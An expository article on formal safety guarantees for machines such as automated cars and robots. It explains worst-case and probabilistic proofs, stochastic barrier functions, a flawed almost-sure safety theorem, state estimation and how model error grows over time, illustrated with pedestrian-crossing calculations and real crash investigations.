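# Provable safety under random dynamics and inaccurate models of humans and other agents

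## What a safety proof claims, and on what it depends

A safety proof shows mathematically that a model of a machine avoids specified unsafe states, either always or with a stated probability. Engineers use such proofs for machines that can injure people and that face more situations than anyone could test. Testing and simulation reveal faults only in the scenarios tried (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, 2016), whereas a proof covers every behaviour of the model, even if there are infinitely many. Researchers have proved such properties for ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. This is still a minority approach. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of work on computer-controlled physical machines, covers 186 articles, of which 34 use formal verification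 or related assurance methods.

A safety proof relies on a model of the machine, its surroundings, and the people and other machines it interacts with. Real events are partly random and the model is partly wrong, so it matters exactly what the proof establishes.

### The parts of a model

A state is a list of the quantities that matter at one moment: near a pedestrian crossing, the position and speed of the car and of each person. The dynamics are the rule that turns one state into the next. In symbols,

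x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where x(k) is the state at time step k, u(k) is the action the machine takes, and w(k) is everything the machine does not choose, such as wind or a pedestrian's next step. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes; control engineers usually call it a controller. Much of the literature works with a finite version of this, the Markov decision process. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define it as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each state and available action, a probability distribution over the next state.

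Besides a model, a safety question needs a safe set S and a horizon T. S contains the states in which nothing forbidden has happened, and T is the number of time steps, possibly infinite, for which the guarantee holds. If "safe" means that nothing ever touches the robot, no proof is possible, because a cyclist can always ride into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use several definitions, including passive safety, which requires the robot to be at rest whenever it and a moving obstacle collide.

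### A car approaching a crossing

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 m/s (36 km/h). It reacts in 0.5 s, covering 5 m, and then brakes at 5 m/s², which takes another 2 s and 10 m. It therefore stops in 2.5 s and 15 m. In the model, pedestrians may turn, dawdle or walk straight for the lane, but they never move faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk. Under this assumption, a pedestrian can cover at most 2 × 2.5 = 5 m while the car is stopping.

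This suggests a policy of braking as soon as anyone is within 5 m of the lane and staying stopped until nobody is. A state counts as safe if the lane is empty or the car is stopped.

The proof assumes that nobody is within 5 m of the lane at the start and that the car never exceeds 10 m/s. Anyone who enters the lane must first come within 5 m of it. At that moment the braking rule applies, and the car stops within 2.5 s, since a lower speed only shortens the stop. The pedestrian needs at least 2.5 s to cover the remaining 5 m, so the car is at rest before anyone steps in front of it. It stays at rest until everyone is more than 5 m away again. The same argument then applies from the beginning, so the guarantee holds over an infinite horizon.

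Mitsch and colleagues proved a much more general result with a theorem prover, for a robot that steers along curves among obstacles moving in any direction at up to a speed V. For a robot that holds its speed v until it brakes, with reaction time r and braking power b, their condition for carrying on reduces to

distance > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + r·(v + V).

With the crossing's numbers, the right-hand side is 10 + 4 + 6 = 20 m, which is the car's 15 m plus the 5 m a pedestrian could cover by walking straight towards it.

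Now suppose someone runs toward the crossing at 3 m/s from 6 m away. The runner reaches the lane in 2 s. The rule triggers after a third of a second, when the runner comes within 5 m, and the car has slowed only to about 4.2 m/s by the time the runner is in the lane. Even if the car had started to react at once, it would still be moving at 2.5 m/s. Every step of the proof was correct, but it assumed that people never exceed 2 m/s, so its guarantee did not cover this runner.

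A designer can raise the limit. Allowing for 3 m/s means braking for anyone within 7.5 m, but allowing for a sprinter at 8 m/s extends that distance to 20 m, and the car would hardly move in a busy street. Somebody has to choose the limit, and the engineering association IEEE has a standard for this, IEEE 2846, which sets minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses almost exactly the crossing problem, namely whether a driver would consider that a pedestrian might jump sideways into the road at any moment. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits for such assumptions from recorded movements, each tied to a measurable rate of occurrence. These limits seem a sensible basis for design, but some real people will fall outside them, and IEEE warns that compliance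 with its companion guidance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The crossing proof gives a worst-case guarantee that, for every sequence of w's the model allows, x(k) is in S for all k ≤ T. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calls this deterministic safety. Its advantage is that it doesn't require estimates of how often pedestrians do anything. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) recommends leaving the behaviour of other agents open in this way, because it is hard to know what the car in front will do, or when. The drawback is that the guarantee gives a sprint that happens once in a decade the same weight as an ordinary walk.

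A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures:

Pr(x(k) is outside S for some k ≤ T) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the failure bound. He and colleagues argue that worst-case proofs are infeasible for machines in open, crowded environments, and that developers should instead prove that the failure rate is below a threshold, such as the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that they cite for aircraft. The bound grows with the horizon it covers. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand exceeds 2 m/s, independently of the others. The crossing proof then yields a failure bound of 0.1% per pedestrian. Over a thousand pedestrians, the chance of meeting at least one who exceeds 2 m/s is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the same proof guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 63%.

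In practice nobody hands the engineer the figure of one in a thousand; it has to come from data. This leads to a guarantee with two probabilities in it:

Pr over the data [ Pr(x(k) is outside S for some k ≤ T) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The confidence 1 − δ is the probability, over the data drawn, that the computed guarantee is correct. Suppose an engineer records 300 pedestrians at the crossing and none exceeds 2 m/s. If more than 1% of pedestrians were faster than that, a recording with no fast pedestrians would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The engineer can therefore state a failure bound of 1% per pedestrian with 95% confidence. The 1% bounds the chance that the next pedestrian exceeds 2 m/s, and the 5% bounds the chance of drawing a recording that makes the 1% bound wrong. If that happened, the true failure rate may be well above 1% on every trip the car makes. The calculation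 also assumes that the recorded and future pedestrians come from the same population, which is doubtful if the engineer recorded at noon and the car drives past when school ends.

### Randomness and ignorance

A gust of wind and an unknown vehicle mass can both prevent a car from stopping as planned, but they call for different treatment. The gust is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the events themselves, which more data does not remove. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true model, such as not knowing the car's mass. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg; weighing the car would remove that uncertainty.

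Suppose the brakes of the car at the crossing deliver a fixed force of 5,000 N. A car of 1,000 kg then brakes at 5 m/s², as assumed. A car of 1,050 kg brakes at only 4.76 m/s² and needs 2.6 s to stop, so the 5 m rule is no longer safe even if every pedestrian keeps to 2 m/s. A 5.2 m rule is safe for every mass in the range. Choosing a rule that is safe across the whole range is the usual remedy when a quantity has known limits but no known probabilities.

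The car's mass is unknown but fixed. If it is 1,050 kg, every stop the car makes is too long, and the errors do not average out over a day's driving as those from gusts might. Computing an average failure rate over the possible masses would mean assigning them a probability distribution, say uniform between the two limits. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for this without information about how likely the various masses are. With such information, a Bayesian treatment is possible. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to a drone. The wind is described by a probability distribution, which is sampled, while the controller must work for every drone mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg. The result is a lower bound on the probability of success that holds for all those masses, with a chosen confidence.

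The line between randomness and ignorance is not always sharp. Whether a gust is truly random or just impractical to measure may be a philosophical question, as the position paper concedes. The two are also often mixed. For example, a pedestrian may or may not run, and the engineer may know only that the probability is between 0.1% and 1%. With learned models, even the split between randomness and ignorance has to be estimated. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method for tuning barrier functions, which are functions of the state that prove a system stays in its safe set. The method uses a group of neural networks, measuring ignorance by how much they disagree and randomness by the spread each one predicts. That seems a reasonable proxy, though networks trained on similar data can agree and all be wrong.

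### The model has the property; does the world fit the model?

A safety proof supports conclusions about a real car only if two claims are true. The first is that all runs of the model, or enough of them, stay in the safe set. The second is that the world behaves as the model allows.

Platzer, one of the developers of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, illustrates the gap between a model and the real system with a verified model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and runs the prover, the proof still succeeds, but it does not make any car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes, to keep the mathematics simple, that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball violates the run-time checks that Platzer derives from the model. Platzer asks whether engineers chose the right model as well as whether they built it correctly.

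The two claims need different evidence. A theorem prover can settle the claim about the model. The other claim also depends on whether the model is realistic, which verification cannot show, according to Mitsch and colleagues. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) says that models of physics "necessarily deviate from reality" and that only measurements during operation can show whether the model represents the physical effects faithfully. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a set of driving rules for automated cars, adds that the software must be faithful to the model.

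For the crossing, the dependence has a simple form:

Pr(someone is in the lane while the car is moving) ≤ Pr(some assumption of the proof fails).

This is only an upper bound, and most people who run towards a road stop at the kerb. But if one pedestrian in a thousand moves faster than assumed, the worst-case proof cannot by itself show that the risk is below one in a thousand, even if a computer has checked it. A probabilistic guarantee improves on this by including such runners in the model and giving them a probability, but that probability is itself an assumption about the world.

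### Where the world departs from the model

Model error is any difference between the model in the proof and the real system. The model may leave out or understate noise, such as gusts and sensor errors. It may also have the physics wrong. For example, if a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 4.5 s to stop, and the 5 m rule should have been a 9 m rule.

Models of people go wrong in less orderly ways. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car fatally struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 s before impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). Braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in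 under 3 s. But the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, discarded her tracking history each time the classification changed, and registered an emergency only 1.2 s before impact. The NTSB named the distracted human operator as the probable cause, so the faulty model was one failure among several, but a valid safety proof that assumed this model of pedestrians would not have protected her.

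The crossing proof also assumes that nobody is within 5 m at the start, which in practice means that the car can see everyone who is. A more recent crash bears on this assumption. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), hit a nine-year-old who came quickly from between two stopped vehicles, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child at once and braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas in Waymo's model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. With the crossing's reaction time and brakes, a car at 17 mph needs 2 s to stop, so it needs a clear view of 4 m beside the lane even for walkers, and a queue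 of cars leaves much less. Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation opened by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns the prior question of whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. For the proof, this means whether the policy should have assumed a hidden child and driven more slowly.

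Unlike weather, people also respond to the machine. He and his colleagues suggest treating anything strongly affected by the machine's behaviour as an adversary, within limits set by law and knowledge of the domain. This is a cautious approach, to a degree that depends on those limits.

Traffic also includes other machines, and its agents differ in dynamics, sensing, goals and rule-following. A lorry brakes more gently than a car, a delivery robot with a low camera cannot see over a bonnet, a taxi driver has a reason to hurry, and a child may not know the rules at all. A proof that gives every agent the car's own limits can fail even when each agent does its best. Suppose a car and the lorry behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the lorry reacts to the car's brake lights in 0.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s². Once the brake lights come on, the car needs 10 m to stop and the lorry needs 21.7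 m. If the lorry was less than 11.7 m behind, it hits the car, even though the car was braking for a pedestrian exactly as its proof required.

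## How random disturbances weaken a barrier proof

The crossing proof works through the cases one by one, but most machines have far too many cases for this. For those machines, engineers look for a barrier function, which computes a number from the state, and check one inequality about how that number changes in a single step. If the inequality holds everywhere and there is no noise, the machine stays in the safe set forever, and engineers don't have to trace its path. Noise usually weakens this guarantee to an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the bound grows with the length of time the proof covers.

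### The proof without noise

Engineers choose the barrier function h so that h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when the state x is in the safe set. The policy must then satisfy

h(x(k+1)) ≥ α·h(x(k))

at every step, for some fixed α between 0 and 1. This is the form used by Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*.

Suppose someone is standing on the crossing as the car approaches. Let h be the car's spare distance in metres, meaning its distance from the crossing minus the distance it needs to stop. With α = 0.9, the car may use up at most a tenth of its spare distance in each step. If it starts with 10 m, it has at least 9 m after one step, 8.1 m after two, and 10 × 0.9ᵏ m after k steps. After 50 steps it may have only 5 cm left, but h never becomes negative. In general, h(x(k)) ≥ αᵏ·h(x(0)) ≥ 0, which proves that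 the car can always stop before the crossing. A smaller α lets the car approach faster without making it less safe.

The function h must leave every state with at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. The distance to the crossing fails this requirement, because a car 1 m away at 10 m/s is still a positive distance from the crossing, but no brakes could stop it in time. Engineers call an h that meets the requirement a control barrier function. They often use it to filter another controller's actions, changing each one only as much as the inequality requires.

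### Why noise rules out "always"

The car must also keep to its lane, since people are waiting on the pavement. Let y be its offset from the centre of the lane in metres, and count it as safe while y is between −1 and 1. In each step the steering removes a tenth of the offset, and wind and bumps add a random shift w:

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + w(k).

Without the shifts, h = 1 − y² never decreases, and the car stays in its lane forever. Suppose the shift w follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A Gaussian has no largest value, so a shift of more than 2 m in one step is extremely unlikely but possible, and it would take the car out of the lane from any starting point within it.

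So in every step, wherever the car is, its chance of leaving is at least some p > 0. Its chance of staying for T steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows. As Cosner and colleagues point out, any system with unbounded disturbances will eventually leave a bounded set with probability 1. How soon it leaves depends on p. At ten steps a second, a p of one in a million means at least a 63% chance of leaving within 28 hours. For the car in its lane, p is so small that nobody would ever see the car leave, but a proof still cannot establish that it will always stay.

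An engineer could cut the bell curve off at, say, five standard deviations, since no real gust is infinitely strong. A worst-case proof may then be possible again. But the engineer has to justify the cut-off, much as the 2 m/s limit for pedestrians in the crossing proof needed justification, and a cut-off high enough to be easy to justify may allow gusts that the steering can't counteract. The alternative is to keep the unbounded noise and accept a finite horizon T and a failure bound ε.

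### From an average to a failure bound

The standard method turns the barrier function upside down, so that a function B measures danger. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, list the conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most b at the start.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most c above its present value.

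The probability of leaving the safe set within T steps is then at most b + cT.

For the car in its lane, B = y² meets these conditions. It equals 1 at the edge of the lane. If the car starts 10 cm off centre, b is 0.1² = 0.01. The expected value of B one step later is 0.81y² + 0.0001, because the steering shrinks the offset and the noise adds its variance. This is at most y² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. The probability that the car leaves the lane within 100 steps, or ten seconds, is therefore at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.02.

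B averages at most 0.02 after 100 steps, and because it is never negative, it can be 1 or more at most 2% of the time. This argument covers only the last step, so it misses cases where the car leaves the lane at step 40 and is back by step 100.

To cover every step at once, the proof needs a supermartingale, which is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. A gambler's wealth in a casino is an example. Ville's inequality states that if a supermartingale W is never negative, then

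Pr(W ever reaches λ) ≤ W(0)/λ.

A gambler who arrives with £1 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever holding £50, whatever the betting system.

B is not quite a supermartingale, because it may rise by c per step on average. The proof repairs this by adding an allowance for all the future rises at the start and using it up as time passes:

W(k) = B(x(k)) + c·(T − k).

In each step, B rises by at most c on average and the allowance falls by exactly c, so W does not rise on average. W starts at no more than b + cT. If the car leaves the lane at any step up to T, B is at least 1 at that step, and so is W. The proof holds W constant from that step on because the fourth condition covers only safe states. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives the bound.

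The bound is correct but may be very loose. Even with no steering, the car would leave its lane within 100 steps only if the shifts added up to 90 cm, a nine-standard-deviation event with a probability below one in a billion billion. Much of the looseness comes from the choice of B. With B = y⁴, b falls to 0.0001 and c to about 0.0000002, and the failure bound drops from 2% to 0.012%.

The term cT matters most for long horizons. With B = y², the bound reaches 1 and becomes useless after 9,900 steps, or 16.5 minutes at ten steps a second. At that rate, proving a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure He and colleagues cite for aircraft, would require c below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If c were zero, the bound would be b for every horizon, as Mazouz and colleagues note. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, no B can have both c = 0 and b below 1, because the true probability of eventually leaving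 the set is 1.

### Keeping the barrier condition on average

Cosner and colleagues stay closer to the original barrier function. They ask for the same inequality as before, but only in expectation:

E[h(x(k+1))] ≥ α·h(x(k)).

Their theorem restates a result that Harold Kushner published in 1967, and it requires h to have an upper limit M. In the simplest case, with h₀ for the value of h at the start,

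Pr(leaving the safe set within T steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·αᵀ.

Ville's inequality also gives this bound when applied to W(k) = 1 − α^(T−k)·h(x(k))/M. W is never negative, because h is at most M, and the condition on h ensures that W does not rise on average. W exceeds 1 whenever h is negative, so its starting value, W(0), bounds the probability that h becomes negative within T steps.

With noise, the safety guarantee depends heavily on α, which made no difference to safety in the noiseless proof. Suppose a machine starts with h₀/M = 0.9 and runs for 100 steps. The bound on its probability of failure is 0.19 for α = 0.999, 0.67 for α = 0.99, and above 0.9999 for α = 0.9. A policy that lets the margin shrink by a tenth per step is safe without noise, but the theorem gives it almost no guarantee with noise. To get a useful bound, the policy has to hold its margin nearly constant on average, as the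 car in its lane does. With h = 1 − y², the car satisfies the condition for α = 0.9999, and the bound is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02, the same as before.

The theorem also bounds the probability of leaving the safe set by a wide margin, which may matter more than briefly touching the boundary. In the example with α = 0.99, the probability that h ever falls below −0.5M is at most 0.52, compared with a bound of 0.67 for leaving the safe set at all.

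There is a practical difficulty in applying the condition. Computing the expected value of h over all possible disturbances is often hard, so many controllers predict the average next state and evaluate h there. For a function that curves downwards, such as 1 − y², this is too optimistic. If the car expects to be at the centre of the lane, h at the expected position is 1, but any shift to either side lowers h, so its average is below 1. Jensen's inequality is the general statement of this fact. Cosner and colleagues bound the gap by

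ψ = (λ/2)·(sum of the variances of the disturbance),

where λ is the greatest curvature of h. In the lane, λ is 2 and the variance is 0.0001, so ψ is 0.0001, which here is exactly the gap. A controller that subtracts ψ from its prediction before checking the inequality satisfies the condition in expectation.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, which had to walk along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. The controller used a simple model with only the robot's position and heading, while the simulation included all 18 degrees of freedom. They treated the mismatch between the two as part of the noise and estimated its mean and variance from 15 minutes of walking. They ran 50 trials with each of three controllers. The controller that had no information about the path's edges strayed furthest. An ordinary barrier condition with α = 0.99 did better, and adding the correction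 ψ gave the fewest and smallest violations.

This is reasonable evidence that the correction helps, but the theorem guarantees little here. Even for a robot that starts on the centre line, α = 0.99 gives an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure after 100 steps. Cosner and colleagues say that their bounds are often quite conservative. They also assume that the disturbances are independent from step to step and that their distribution is known exactly. A robot whose simple model is wrong in the same direction at every step violates the independence assumption, and a mismatch between two models seems likely to produce such errors.

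### A proof of safety with probability 1, and its error

Some researchers hoped to avoid finite horizons. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, studied machines that move and react continuously and are disturbed by Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any period of length t is Gaussian with variance t. Clark required the drift of h, its expected rate of change, to be at least −h while h is positive. Without noise, this condition keeps the system safe because h decays no faster than an exponential and so never reaches zero. Clark's theorem stated that the system also stays in the safe set for all time with probability 1 when there is noise. In Clark's simulation, several agents safely avoided one another and reached their destinations.

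The theorem is false, as *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows with a short counterexample. The system is Brownian motion with no control, and h(x) = x, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. The drift is zero, which is at least −x everywhere in this set, so the theorem's condition holds. But Brownian motion wanders below zero and so leaves the safe set.

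A symmetry argument gives the probability that a path reaches zero. Once a path touches zero, it is equally likely to be above or below zero at any later time. The probability of having touched zero by time t is therefore twice the probability of being below zero at time t. For a path that starts at x = 1, this probability is 0.32 by time 1 and 0.92 by time 100, and it tends to 1 as t grows. The condition limits the average movement of h but not its spread.

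Clark's proof contained a subtle error. Clark picked a level of h and split time at the moments when h crosses it, upwards and downwards in turn. He then established an inequality on the first interval and extended it to each later interval by induction. This covers all of time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But a Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often within any time interval afterwards, however short, so all the crossing times in the proof coincide. The induction passes through infinitely many intervals of length zero and never covers any time after the first crossing. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues had used the guarantee.

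They also show what a correct condition looks like. Write μ for the drift of h and σ for the strength of the noise in h. Safety with probability 1 follows if

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²·κ(h),

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Near the boundary the right-hand side vanishes, so the drift away from the boundary must be at least about σ²/h. With σ = 1, that means a drift of 10 at h = 0.1 and 1,000 at h = 0.001, without limit as h approaches zero. No car has steering or brakes that can do this.

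Even a drift that becomes infinite at the boundary may not keep the system from reaching it. A proof by So and colleagues shows that the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability if σ is constant and the drift grows only like 1/√h. The drift has to grow faster than that, and σ²/(2h) is just enough to keep h from ever reaching zero.

A digital controller that acts at fixed intervals cannot use this workaround. Between two actions, a Gaussian disturbance has some chance of carrying the machine out of the safe set, however hard the controller pushed beforehand. Under such unbounded noise, it seems that a digital controller can be guaranteed safe only over a finite horizon and only up to a positive failure probability ε.

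### Tighter bounds

If failure bounds are unavoidable, they should be as close as possible to the true failure probability. In principle, a computer can find the exact probability by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For each earlier step, it is the average of the probabilities already computed for the states to which that step may lead. This takes too much computation when the state has many components, so barrier functions provide an upper bound instead.

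Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, compared the two calculations and found that the older barrier conditions were stricter than necessary in unsafe states. They relaxed the conditions there and tested the result on a system that multiplies its state by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5 at each step. Its exact failure probability over 50 steps is 23.2%. The best bound from the older conditions was 59.0%, and the best from the new ones was 58.9%. The new conditions helped more when a parameter of the method was badly chosen, giving 59.2% instead of 74.3% at one setting. On a second example, a random walk over 20 steps, both sets of conditions gave 19%, although the symmetry argument used above for Brownian motion shows that the true probability is below 6%.

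More flexible barrier functions seem to help more. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into cells and give B a separate constant value in each. The expected value of B after a step is then a weighted sum of the cell values, and a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently, can find the values and the controller together. For an unstable system with two state variables, 81 cells gave a failure bound of 30% over 50 steps, and 100 cells gave 2% (b = 0.002, c = 0.00036) after 2.4 seconds of computing. With an obstacle in the middle of the safe set, the bound was 4%, usefully close to the 1.2% of simulated runs (6 of 500) that hit the obstacle or left the set.

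However, the computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a wheeled robot with four state variables, calculating a failure bound of 5% took 2,400 cells and 66 minutes. That bound covered 50 steps of a hundredth of a second each, or half a second of driving.

An upper limit on the probability of staying safe helps show how loose a lower limit might be. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions for such an upper limit, and hence for a lower limit on the probability of failure. Unlike earlier conditions of this type, these do not require a bounded function, so they allow ordinary polynomials even when the state can be arbitrarily large. An engineer with both limits on the probability of staying safe knows that the true value lies between them, and can tell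 whether to look for a better proof or a better controller.

### When the machine must estimate its own state

All these bounds assume that the controller knows the state exactly. A real car estimates its position, and everyone else's, from noisy sensors, so h may look positive when it is negative. Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, handle this by choosing a threshold r. If the true h becomes negative, then either the estimate of h had fallen to r or below, or the estimate was too high by at least r. They bound the two probabilities separately and add them. With α = 1 and sensors of constant quality, the result is

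Pr(failure within T steps) ≤ exp(−(h₀ − r)²/(2V)) + (T + 1)·exp(−r²/(2τ²)),

where h₀ is now the estimate at the start, τ is the typical size of the estimation error, and V adds up the variances of the random changes in the estimate over the T steps.

Suppose the car estimates that it has 2 m to spare, its estimate shifts at random by about 5 cm per step, and the typical error is 10 cm. Over 100 steps, V is 0.25. With r = 0.5 m, the two terms are 1.1% and 0.04%. With r = 0.4 m, they are 0.6% and 3.4%. The second term rises because an error of 40 cm at some point in 100 steps is much more likely than one of 50 cm. The engineer can search for the r that gives the smallest total.

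Lin and Egerstedt's controller also keeps an extra margin that is proportional to the uncertainty of its prediction and grows near obstacles. In their simulations of 500 trips through a corridor with 11 obstacles, the controller avoided collisions in 99.0% of trips and always reached the goal. A version of Cosner and colleagues' condition, adapted to estimated states, also always reached the goal but avoided collisions in only 69.0% of trips. A third method, which required each step to be safe with high probability, avoided collisions in 95.8% of trips but reached the goal in only 12.6% because it was too cautious to get past the obstacles. When the controllers also had to estimate which obstacle surface was nearest, their collision-avoidance rates fell to 95.6%, 62.2% and 75.8%, respectively.

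In simulation, the extra margin raised the safety rate from 69.0% to 99.0%, but the theorem does not guarantee the higher rate because its failure bound is the same with or without the margin. The theorem also assumes that large estimation errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. This is plausible for position errors of a few centimetres, but not for a perception system like the one in the Tempe crash, which kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

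## How a small model error grows over time

The failure bounds for noisy machines hold only if the model gives the right probability to every disturbance. Real models get some probabilities slightly wrong, and the error accumulates with each action the machine takes. If the machine acts ten times a second, an error too small to notice in one step can grow larger than the proven failure bound within a few seconds.

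### The error in one step

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 1 for models with no possible outcomes in common. For example, a model might give a pedestrian waiting at the kerb a 90% chance of standing still for the next tenth of a second, a 9.9% chance of walking and a 0.1% chance of running, when the true figures are 90%, 9.8% and 0.2%. The two probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the distance is 0.001.

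An equivalent definition of distance makes the next proof short. If two distributions are at distance η, we can draw one outcome from each so that the two outcomes are the same with probability 1 − η.

### Adding up the steps

Let η be the largest one-step distance between the model and the real system, over all states and actions. Imagine running the two side by side from the same state and drawing their next states in this way. They part in the first step with probability at most η. If they have not parted, the policy picks the same action for both, and they part in the second step with probability at most η. The probability that they part at some point in T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ, which is slightly less than ηT. If they never part, the real system is safe whenever the model is. So for a proof with failure bound ε,

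true failure probability ≤ ε + ηT.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) proves a version in which the error may vary from step to step and the loss is the sum of the one-step errors.

Suppose a proof for the crossing gives a failure bound of 10⁻⁶ over 60 steps, or six seconds, and the model of the pedestrians has η = 10⁻⁴. The failure bound for the real crossing is then 10⁻⁶ + 60 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.6%. Tightening the proof's bound to 10⁻⁹ would barely change this figure. To keep the contribution from model error to at most 10⁻⁶, the engineer would need η to be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ or less. With η = 10⁻⁴, the bound reaches 1 within 10,000 steps, which is less than 17 minutes, and so no longer guarantees anything.

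The true failure probability may be far lower than the bound. If the model is wrong only about which way distant people turn their heads, the error adds no danger. But if the missing 10⁻⁴ is the chance per step that someone jumps in front of the moving car, the true failure probability is about 0.6%. Tightening the bound requires knowing which events the model gets wrong.

When a guarantee limits the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the chance of having any, the error can grow with the square of the horizon. The model's probabilities for step t may be wrong by ηt, and these errors add up to ηT(T + 1)/2, or 0.18 unsafe steps at the crossing. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this squared growth as a major issue for learned models.

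### How accurate each step has to be

By the same inequality, an engineer who wants to lose at most a probability ℓ over T steps needs a model accurate to about ℓ/T in each step. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) applies this to an agent that learns a model of its surroundings. Before each action, the agent simulates possible futures in the learned model. If too many of them contain a violation, a backup policy takes over. In the paper's experiments, the agent looked 30 steps ahead with a tolerance of 0.09, so the paper's theorem requires the model to be accurate to 0.003 in every state.

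That requirement is too weak by a factor of two. The estimate has two sources of error, the model and the limited number of simulated futures, and the theorem allows half the tolerance for each. Its proof bounds the model's error by ηT/2, but a model that overlooks a failure of probability η in every step is wrong by almost ηT. The requirement should be ℓ/(2T), which is 0.0015 here.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), their later extension to continuous states, gives a sufficient condition that limits a different measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to ℓ²/(2T²). By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the total variation distance is then at most ℓ/(2T).

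Such accuracy takes a lot of data. The 2023 paper shows that, for a model that counts how often each next state occurs, about 36 million visits to a single state are enough for an accuracy of 0.0015 with 95% confidence, given four possible next states and a fixed choice of action. This number grows with the square of the horizon, because doubling the horizon halves the permitted error, and halving the error takes four times as much data.

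Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that it is a strong assumption for the model to be this accurate in every state, and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. In one run on each of five Atari video games, their agent committed 21% to 97% fewer violations during training than the same agent without the shield. So a shield can be useful even when the model's accuracy is unknown. But the agent still committed 132,147 violations in the driving game Enduro, and counting violations doesn't show whether the model met the theorem's condition.

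### Errors that averages hide

The η in the bound is the error in the worst state, but engineers usually measure the average error over recorded data. An average error of 10⁻⁴ may mean that the model is perfect in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and completely wrong in the other one, such as when a ball rolls into the road. The average error is enough for a guarantee about the average trip, but only if it is measured over the states that the machine visits under its final policy, which may differ from the states in recordings of human drivers.

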